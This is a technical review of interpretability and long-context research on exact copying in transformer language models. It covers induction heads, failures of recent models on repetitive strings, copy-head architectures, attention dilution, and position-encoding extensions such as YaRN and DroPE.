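| Task | Guarantee for longer inputs? | Pretrained models, up to 50 tokens | Fine-tuned GPT-2, 101 to 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve a neighbour of a unique token | yes | better on the right | perfect |
| Retrieve a neighbour of the first occurrence | yes | poor | perfect |
| Retrieve a neighbour of the last occurrence | no | poor | accuracy fell |
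| Copy unique tokens | yes | forward nearly perfect, backward worse | perfect |
| Copy repeated tokens | no | forward nearly perfect, backward worse | accuracy fell |

After fine-tuning, the results matched the theory on every task. The difference between left and right largely disappeared, so it came from pretraining, but the models still failed on longer inputs. The researchers reported only runs in which the training loss reached zero, so these failures occurred in models that had learned the short inputs.

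A model that matches a fixed number of tokens would likely show this drop in copying. The paper's examples of repeated copying use only digits. In random strings of digits, a lookup on four digits would fail on about 10% of 50-digit strings and 37% of 100-digit strings, while a lookup on five would fail on about 1% and 4%. Fine-tuning on short strings does little to train the model to match more than about five digits.

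### Induction and anti-induction heads

Veitsman and colleagues traced the gap between forward and backward copying to two circuits that share a previous-token head, which stores at each position the token before it. An induction head uses this stored token as the key to match, while an anti-induction head copies it. In the string A B C, an anti-induction head copies backwards from B by attending to B and outputting the A stored there.

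From each token in the copy, an induction head attends to the token after the matching one in the source, and an anti-induction head attends to the matching token itself. The researchers measured how strongly each head showed these two patterns. Fine-tuning on forward copying strengthened the induction heads, and fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads.

They then disabled each circuit with a form of path patching. In one run of the model, they blocked every head from passing information from one source token to the next, and saved the keys and values. In a second run, they inserted the saved keys wherever a token in the copy attended to the token that followed it in the source. Since these keys contained nothing about the previous token, induction could no longer work. They disabled anti-induction similarly, by inserting the saved values wherever a token in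 the copy attended to its own occurrence in the source.

In the fine-tuned models, disabling induction reduced forward copying to zero and left backward copying intact, while disabling anti-induction did the reverse. In the pretrained models, the pattern was the same but weaker. These results are good evidence that each direction depends on its own circuit. But the strings had only 3 to 10 letters and no repeats, so the experiment did not test how either circuit behaves on long or ambiguous strings.

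The researchers suggest that pretraining favours induction because it is the more natural task. A repeated phrase is usually a good guide to what comes next, which is what a language model predicts, whereas text rarely requires it to produce the token that came before. They did not examine the training data, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

### Does pretraining remove the limit?

Veitsman and colleagues conclude that pretraining strengthens some abilities but does not remove the limits on length generalisation. The fine-tuning results support this directly, but they come from one model, GPT-2, which uses the absolute positions that the theory covers. The theory does not cover RoPE, which Llama and Qwen use.

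For RoPE, the researchers tested small transformers trained from scratch on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Retrieval worked on longer inputs, as predicted, but models trained directly to copy unique tokens did not generalize perfectly to longer strings. When the researchers repeatedly applied a model trained to retrieve the next token, it copied longer strings correctly. This shows that a RoPE transformer can have weights that copy longer strings, but not that training on copying will find them. The researchers also used a scaling factor of 32, which slows every rotation and so makes a content match less sensitive to distance.

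*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* provides some of the missing evidence on pretrained RoPE models. The researchers pretrained models of three sizes with a context window of about 2,000 tokens, then fine-tuned them on two-symbol strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The unequal strings are like those used in fine-tuning, in that one symbol could be more common than the other. The recursive strings contain long repeated sections and were new to the models.

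| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Unequal, 1K | Unequal, 2K | Unequal, 4K | Recursive, 1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 7 billion | 97.2 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 14.4 |
| 730 million | 15 billion | 97.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 15.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 28 billion | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 21.6 |
| 730 million | 100 billion | 99.6 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 24.7 |

With nearly seven times as much pretraining, the 730-million-parameter model's accuracy rose from 11% to 29% at twice the training length but did not improve at four times the training length. A 1.4-billion-parameter model with 2D-RoPE and the same training scored 100% at 2,000 tokens and 92% at 4,000. At this scale, the position encoding matters much more than the amount of pretraining. These longer copies exceed the context window, unlike those in the GPT-2 test, so unfamiliar positions may account for part of the decline. Unfamiliar positions do not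 explain the low scores on recursive strings of 1,000 tokens.

The results for the larger pretrained models are harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 has a context window of 128,000 tokens, so its errors in copying a 500-token paragraph are not necessarily failures of length generalisation. Veitsman and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which lengths are familiar to these models, and they leave open whether length generalisation matters for a model trained on such long contexts. A long context window does not settle the question, because a model trained on many documents of 100,000 tokens may still have rarely had to reproduce 500 tokens of highly repetitive text without an error.

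### Exact copying by models of 2026

Two studies have since tested commercial models on exact copying, and both found failures on repetitive strings well within the models' context windows. In June 2026, *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus on strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols, each chosen to be a single token for the model.

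Some strings consisted of 95% a's and 5% b's. The researchers built others recursively, starting from one symbol and repeatedly joining two copies of the string with a random symbol between them. For example, 0 might become 0 1 0, and then 0 1 0 0 0 1 0. All the models became less accurate as the strings grew, and accuracy often fell well below 50%. The models also made errors when converting lists of 200 to 500 periodic measurements into Python lists, a task closer to the copying a programming assistant has to do. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on two-symbol copying did not remove the problem.

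Longer strings contain more repetition and give a model more chances to make a mistake. To isolate the effect of repetition, the researchers fixed the length at 1,000 letters. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 letters to fill the string, then changed each letter with a probability between 2% and 30%. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen all copied less accurately when more of the blocks remained intact. The random changes make the string easier to copy because they break up the repetition and give the model distinctive places to match.

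Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy random and repetitive strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random letters almost perfectly but failed on long runs of one letter, writing too many or too few. Qwen3.5 returned nothing in 69 of 250 trials with a single repeated letter and in 43 of 250 with a mixture of runs, but never with random letters. These empty answers may not have the same cause as the miscounts.

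Tokenization may help with random letters, since combining several letters into one token leaves fewer tokens to copy and makes chance repeats rarer. It does not help with runs of a single letter, because the tokens still repeat. One OpenAI tokenizer turns 300 b's into 75 identical four-letter tokens, so the model still has trouble stopping at the right point.

These results count against a simpler explanation, that a model makes small random slips at a constant rate. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the accumulation of such slips to explain why perfect copies of data become rare beyond a certain length. It adds that training minimises the average loss per token, which does not guarantee a perfect long output. Slips must accumulate to some extent, but a constant rate would affect random and repetitive strings of the same length equally. A model that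 copied 95% of random 3,000-letter strings perfectly would make only about one error in 58,000 letters, so failures on much shorter repetitive strings require a far higher error rate in particular places.

*When Copying Is Hard* (2026) also finds that errors cluster. In its benchmark, models are instructed to reproduce a long passage, and standard decoding failed consistently across model families and sizes. The models departed from the source mid-passage or continued past its end. They usually gave the correct token a much higher score than any alternative, but errors occurred where this lead was small. A small lead would be expected where several earlier matches support different continuations, though other causes of uncertainty could also produce it.

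None of these tests shows how far the commercial models can copy beyond their training lengths, because the lengths of the copies in their training data are not public. In most cases, the researchers also switched off or limited the models' reasoning, though Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini with reasoning set to medium. The tests therefore mainly measure direct copying, rather than what a model could do by splitting a string into numbered pieces and checking the result.

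A model with access to a programming tool does not need to copy text token by token. Veitsman and colleagues had to tell the instruction-tuned models not to write code, because the models otherwise wrote programs to solve the tasks. They suggest letting the model call a program to copy text such as DNA sequences and long cryptographic keys. *When Copying Is Hard* instead uses a method called CopyGen to change how the model chooses its output tokens. CopyGen improved accuracy and speed on four tasks with three language models.

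## Induction over long distances and past the training window

Repetition and distance can both cause copying errors, and tests on ordinary or repetitive text mix the two. Testing on random tokens from a large vocabulary separates them. Among 1,024 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 49,152, only about 2% have a duplicate, so a head that matches a single token almost always finds the right place. If a model copies these sequences less accurately as they get longer, ambiguous matches are not the main cause.

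### Repeating random tokens inside the window

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, tested language models with 1.7 billion parameters that they had pretrained on 200 billion tokens of web text in 4,096-token sequences. Their test, which they took from Olsson and colleagues, presents a run of random tokens and then repeats it. The first run is unpredictable, but an induction head can predict every token of the repeat after the first. In a sequence of 2,048 tokens, the repeat distance is 1,024 tokens.

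The researchers measured the loss on the repeat, which is the average of −ln(probability of the right token). Perfect prediction gives 0, and a uniform guess over the vocabulary gives ln 49,152, or 10.8. The ordinary models' loss rose with the repeat distance. The loss for the model with full attention reached 13.8 in sequences of 2,048 tokens, only half the length of its training window.

A loss above 10.8 could mean that the model copied the wrong tokens, or that it had largely stopped copying and was predicting from general token frequency. Language models expect common tokens more than rare ones, which gives a higher loss than a uniform guess when the tokens are uniformly random. The model's loss on the first run, where copying is impossible, would therefore be a better baseline than the uniform guess.

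The position encoding may also have contributed. Godey and Artzi say they ran their full-attention and hybrid models with YaRN, which modifies RoPE for longer windows, and turned it on only after pretraining. If they used it in this test too, part of the loss may come from the modified rotations.

Tests with random tokens also cover only one of the ways language models copy. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish induction heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied verbatim. Copying random tokens depends on the token-level heads, so a model that fails the random-token test might still reproduce the meaning of an ordinary sentence at the same distance.

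### A pointer beside the output layer

In an ordinary language model, the last layer produces a vector at each position, and the output layer compares it with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. Godey and Artzi keep the output layer and add a copy head, which scores earlier positions instead of vocabulary tokens. The copy head computes a query from the current position's final vector and a key from each position's final vector, then applies softmax to their dot products to get a weight for each position. The probability it gives to a token is the total weight on the positions that hold that token.

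The model mixes the two predictions:

prediction = (1 − λ) × output layer's prediction + λ × copy head's prediction, where λ = c(1 − s)

Here c is the gate, the probability that the output layer assigns to a special copy token that never occurs in the text. The sink is an extra key that belongs to no position, and s is the weight it receives. When nothing in the context fits, weight on the sink shifts the prediction back to the output layer. With c = 0.9 and s = 0.1, for example, the copy head supplies 81% of the prediction. Training uses only the usual next-token loss, without labels for when to copy.

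The copy head does the work of an induction head at the very end of the network, so the layers below it still have to do the work of a previous-token head. The copy head's scores include neither a rotation nor a distance penalty, so it works like a NoPE head.

With the copy head, the full-attention and hybrid models predicted the repeated tokens almost perfectly at every length tested. The hybrid interleaves full-attention layers with layers that attend only to the last 256 tokens. The models with a copy head also had 4 ordinary induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. Godey and Artzi counted a head as an induction head if tokens in the repeat gave an average attention weight of more than 0.3 to the token that followed their earlier occurrence. They made these counts at a repeat distance of 64, so the counts show that the copy head does some of the copying that induction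 heads would otherwise do, but they don't explain why the ordinary model failed at 1,024.

### Retrieval up to 64,000 tokens

The random-token test stayed inside the training window. To go beyond it, Godey and Artzi ran a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they hid a seven-digit number in 1,000 to 64,000 tokens of filler text and asked for it at the end. The longest texts were 16 times the training window. Godey and Artzi used seven text lengths and eight depths (positions of the number in the text), with 200 examples of each combination. They also included a sliding-window model, in which every layer can attend only to the last 256 tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

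| Model | Average without copy head | Average with copy head | Results past the 4,096-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 49.7 | 54.8 | at 8,000 tokens, 48 without and 84 with; both fail from 16,000 |
| Hybrid | 58.2 | 83.6 | without, 64 at 8,000 and 12 at 64,000; with, 60 to 84 from 16,000 on |
| Sliding window | 14.3 | 99.4 | without, only needles near the end; with, nearly perfect throughout |

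The averages depend heavily on which lengths are tested. Up to 4,000 tokens, the full-attention and hybrid models found the number almost every time, with or without the copy head. The copy head improved the full-attention model's results only at 8,000 tokens, and it did not change the length at which that model failed completely.

The same kind of copy head worked in the sliding-window model and failed in the full-attention model, so the cause of the failure probably lies in the layers below the head. In the sliding-window model, those layers never compare tokens more than 255 places apart, however long the text is. Only the copy head looks further back, and it has no position signal. Hard-ALiBi, which copied strings 20 times longer than those in training, divides the work in nearly the same way. In the full-attention model, the layers that prepare the copy head's queries and keys have to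 work at distances longer than those in training.

However, the models also differ in their position encoding, which might have caused some of the failures. The full-attention and hybrid models used YaRN, set for a window four times as long, while the sliding-window model kept plain RoPE. The full-attention models already failed at 16,000 tokens, so their failure did not depend on exceeding the length YaRN was set for.

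The needle was also easy to recognise, because the filler was 15 repeated sentences and the number was the only unusual item. A pointer that reaches back 64,000 tokens can still fail to tell similar items apart. RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks, includes three versions in which the model has to pick one of several labelled needles. At 4,000 tokens, inside the training window, the sliding-window model with a copy head got 39%, 3% and 7% right on these versions, and the full-attention model with a copy head got 67%, 4% and 8%.

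Another experiment supports the idea that the lower layers limit the copy head. Godey and Artzi fine-tuned their models to answer questions from two relevant paragraphs mixed with 5 to 50 irrelevant ones, then tested them with up to 500 irrelevant ones. In one version, the models processed each paragraph separately, so the lower layers did not have to work over long distances, and only the copy head connected the question to the paragraphs. With 500 irrelevant paragraphs, these models gave the exact answer 34% to 38% of the time, at least as often as any model that attended to all the paragraphs directly.

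In ordinary documents, the sliding-window model's copy head also pointed more than 2,000 tokens back on average at position 16,000. All these results come from one preprint whose largest models have 1.7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether much larger models would need a copy head to do the same.

### Does the output layer hold back learning to copy?

Godey and Artzi attribute most of the benefit to a better training signal. The output layer multiplies a vector of D numbers by a matrix W to get one score for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. During training, the error in these V scores has to travel back through the same matrix to reach the rest of the network:

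signal to the layers below = Wᵀ × (predicted probabilities − correct answer)

This turns V numbers into D and removes everything at right angles to the columns of W. In the smallest model, with 135 million parameters, D is 576 and V is 49,152. Measurements showed that the error signal lost more than 99% of its length. The copy head compresses the signal much less because it has one key for each earlier position instead of one row for each token in the vocabulary. Early in a sequence, it kept up to 85% of the length.

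The 99% figure makes the loss look more complete than it is. If W were a random matrix of this size, the lost part would have √(1 − 576/49,152), or 99.4%, of the signal's length. Because the two parts are at right angles, the surviving part would still have about 11%. The lost part also corresponds to changes in the scores that no change in the final vector could produce. Losing it therefore does not prove that the layers below cannot learn to copy.

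A synthetic task gives more direct evidence. The researchers trained 135-million-parameter models on sequences that repeat a single randomly chosen symbol, with vocabularies of 8,000 to 512,000 symbols. With the largest vocabulary, the ordinary model predicted only 34% of the symbols correctly, while the model with a copy head solved the task at every vocabulary size. A large vocabulary can therefore interfere with even very simple copying. But the task requires no matching over a distance, because every earlier position holds the right answer.

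Godey and Artzi tested their explanation with two controls, each on 135-million-parameter models trained once. In the first, they let the copy head make predictions but blocked its error signal from reaching the layers below. The improvement in loss on ordinary text shrank from 0.031 to 0.008, which shows that most of the benefit depends on training the lower layers through the copy head. It does not show that the output layer was the obstacle, because the blocked signal would also have taught the lower layers to provide the queries and keys that the copy head needs.

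To remove the supposed obstacle, the researchers' second control trained models on bytes instead of tokens. This reduces the vocabulary to 257 entries, fewer than the 576 numbers in the final vector, so the output layer loses none of the signal. The copy head remained in use but no longer helped, with a loss of 0.6918 per byte compared with 0.6908 for the ordinary model. This result fits the researchers' explanation better than the first control does. However, byte-level models also differ in other ways, since 2,048 bytes cover far less text than 2,048 tokens and the next byte is often easy to guess from the current word.

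Both controls measured loss on ordinary text, so neither tests whether the output layer causes the failure on random tokens. The explanation also does not by itself account for the effect of distance, because the output layer is the same whether the repeat is 64 or 1,024 tokens back. A poor training signal could leave a model with weak induction heads, but something else has to make those heads worse at longer distances.

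### Attention dilution as a further cause

Weak heads and attention dilution together could produce this pattern. Suppose an induction head scores the right token 6 above every other. Softmax then gives that token 87% of the attention weight among 64 tokens but only 28% among 1,024. Suppose also that an attention weight of 100% would raise the token's score in the output layer by 15, and that the increase is proportional to the weight. If all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary otherwise have equal scores, the model gives the right token a probability of about 90% with 64 tokens in context and 0.14% with 1,024.

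As with diluted copying of random letters, the right token is still the most likely, but the loss rises from about 0.1 to 6.6. Dilution raises the loss so much because the vocabulary is large, and thousands of unlikely tokens together take up much of the probability. The random-token result of 13.8 may therefore exaggerate how often the model would make a copying error, though the model's frequency preferences could also make another token more likely than a weakly supported correct one.

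If a head's attention scores have fixed limits, its attention must become diluted once the input is long enough. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that every softmax head that attends to the whole input has such limits. The vocabulary is finite, the feed-forward layers are continuous, and attention takes averages, so the vectors in later layers stay within a bounded region.

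How soon this matters depends on the spread between a head's highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues measured this spread while two Gemma models read a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B, with maximums of 14.8 and 32.7. The table shows the largest weight a single token could get at a given spread, if every other token had the lowest score.

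| Spread | 4,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 (average, Gemma 2B) | 7% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 14.8 (maximum, Gemma 2B) | 99.8% | 98% | 73% |
| 32.7 (maximum, Gemma 7B) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An average head in these models cannot concentrate its attention on one token among 4,000, but the sharpest heads could do so in much longer texts. The measurements do not show which heads are induction heads, but those could be among the sharpest.

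The same researchers measured how dilution affects accuracy on a simple retrieval task. They trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, then tested it on larger sets. They also tried an adaptive temperature, which multiplies the scores by a larger factor when attention is more spread out. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten training runs.

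| Items | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 98.6 | 89.7 | 53.8 | 22.6 | 12.4 |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6 | 89.9 | 57.7 | 24.9 | 14.0 |

The adaptive temperature helped by at most about 4 percentage points. One reason is that the head sometimes gives a wrong item the highest score, and sharpening attention then favours that item. This becomes more likely in larger sets because more items come close to the maximum. In copying, the right match stays just as exact as the string grows, so these results probably overstate how quickly dilution would damage an induction head.

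The copy head, however, also uses softmax, and in the sliding-window model it found the needle among 64,000 tokens after training on 4,096. To keep the same weight on the right token when the sequence is 16 times longer, a head needs to increase that token's attention score lead over the other tokens by only 2.8 (ln 16). Dilution is therefore unlikely to explain failures at these lengths in a head that has learned a strong match, but it could well explain them in a head with a weak one.

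### Stretching the window with YaRN

Dilution happens with any position encoding, but in RoPE models, text past the training window also produces rotations not seen in training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) describes raising the base of the rotations as the main remedy, with refinements such as NTK-aware scaling and YaRN. These methods slow some of the rotations to keep longer texts within the range of angles covered in training.

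Position interpolation, the simplest way to extend the window by a factor s, slows the rotation of every pair of coordinates by s. NTK-aware scaling slows the slowest pair by about s and faster pairs progressively less. YaRN leaves the fastest pairs unchanged, slows the slowest by s, and blends the two treatments for the pairs in between.

Slowing the fast-rotating dimension pairs should break the textbook previous-token head, whose queries are offset by one token's rotation at the original speed. If position interpolation halves that speed and the weights stay the same, the head attends two tokens back instead of one. Given A B C A, the induction head would then match the final A to C and copy C instead of B. NTK-aware scaling and YaRN mostly avoid this because they keep the fastest rotations close to their original speed.

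In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model with a 2,048-token window. They hid a seven-digit number at every depth in text two, four and eight times as long as the window. Position interpolation scored zero at twice the window. A broken previous-token head would produce this result, but so could other causes. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the other methods and of a model that could see only the last 2,048 tokens.

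| Method | 2× window | 4× window | 8× window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect retrieval from the last 2,048 tokens only | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 29.8 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| YaRN | 48.3 | 25.6 | 12.2 |
| LongRoPE2 (a later scaling method) | 44.2 | 26.2 | 16.5 |
| DroPE | 74.9 | 55.0 | 52.2 |

The needles are spread evenly by depth, so half of them fall in the last half of a text twice as long as the window, which explains the first row. YaRN's results match that row closely. This fits the researchers' separate finding that a model with YaRN behaves much like one whose input has been cropped to the training window. It still predicts text well but cannot retrieve anything from further back. Godey and Artzi's full-attention model, which also used YaRN without further training, found 48% of needles at twice its window but none at four times.

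Gelberg and colleagues argue that any method of this kind must disturb content matching. In SmolLM, 11 of the 32 pairs in each head rotate too slowly to complete a turn within 2,048 tokens. To keep their angles within the training range, a method must slow these pairs by a factor of at least s. Heads mainly use these pairs to match content, so slowing them alters the heads' attention most at long distances.

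The paper illustrates this with two heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B, at twofold extension. YaRN hardly changed the average attention of a head that attends by position, but it substantially shifted the attention that a content-matching head gave to the tokens around a needle. The example shows that the shift occurs, but not that it causes the retrieval failures. An ideal induction head should benefit from slower rotations, because its match would then depend less on distance. If slower rotations cause the failures, it must be because trained heads depend on the angles at which they learned to match.

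One response is to modify only some heads. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) applies YaRN to the half of the heads that rank highest on a score computed from their weights. Induction heads in another model tended to rank low, so this method may leave many of them unchanged. The test measures only perplexity, not retrieval.

Further training on long texts is the more common way to make an extended window work, and it seems to reuse existing heads. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) examines retrieval heads, which copy relevant information from far back in the text. A version of Llama 2 7B trained further to handle 80,000 tokens used the same retrieval heads as the original model. Retrieval heads differ somewhat from induction heads, because they find the information needed to answer a question instead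 of continuing a repeated sequence. So the result suggests, but does not prove, that induction heads also survive this training.

### Dropping position encodings after pretraining

Gelberg and colleagues propose DroPE, which removes RoPE from a pretrained model and then briefly continues training at the original length. This leaves no rotations that could reach unfamiliar angles. RoPE still helps positional heads form at the start of training. At initialisation, the gradient that pushes heads to attend to the previous token was much smaller in NoPE models than in RoPE models, and the difference was larger in deeper layers.

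The researchers attribute this to the small random values that training starts with. At that point all the token vectors are nearly alike, so a head without position information attends almost evenly to everything before it. This averages the vectors and keeps them alike in the next layer, so later heads have little information for telling positions apart.

To test the method with equal training budgets, the researchers trained models of about 500 million parameters on 16 billion tokens with a window of 1,024. The DroPE model used RoPE for the first 14 billion tokens and no position encoding for the rest. They then hid four labelled numbers in texts twice as long as the training window. The table gives the success rate in per cent for questions asking for one of the numbers and for questions asking for several.

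| Model | One of several numbers | Several numbers at once |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 0.5 | 17.8 |
| RoPE with NTK-aware scaling | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| ALiBi | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| NoPE throughout | 36.2 | 9.2 |
| DroPE | 41.6 | 28.0 |

The NoPE model, which never had position encoding, did almost as well as DroPE when it had to give one number, so most of DroPE's lead over the RoPE models on that task seems to come from having no position encoding at test time. On the harder task, NoPE fell behind even the two scaled RoPE models, so early training with RoPE probably matters more there.

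The comparison on SmolLM is less even because DroPE received at least 30 billion tokens of additional training, while the scaling methods changed the original model without further training. Some of DroPE's lead in the earlier table could therefore come from the extra training, although all of that training was at the original length.

DroPE also corrects for attention dilution. On longer texts, Gelberg and colleagues multiply the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of s, the text's length divided by the training window. They chose the factor to minimise perplexity at the longer length, which gave 1 + 0.412 ln s for the model trained from scratch and 1 + 0.103 ln s for SmolLM. At twice the window, these factors are 1.29 and 1.07. The dilution formula implies scaling by the logarithm of the text's length, which would give 1.10 and 1.09.

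The fitted factor for SmolLM is close to that rule, while the other model needed much more sharpening. The paper describes this correction only for DroPE and does not test DroPE without it, so its results combine the effects of removing RoPE and sharpening attention. Even with both changes, SmolLM missed nearly half of the needles at eight times its window. Attention may still be somewhat diluted, or the model may have trouble finding neighbouring tokens late in a long text without RoPE. Unfamiliar rotations cannot be the cause, because DroPE removes them.
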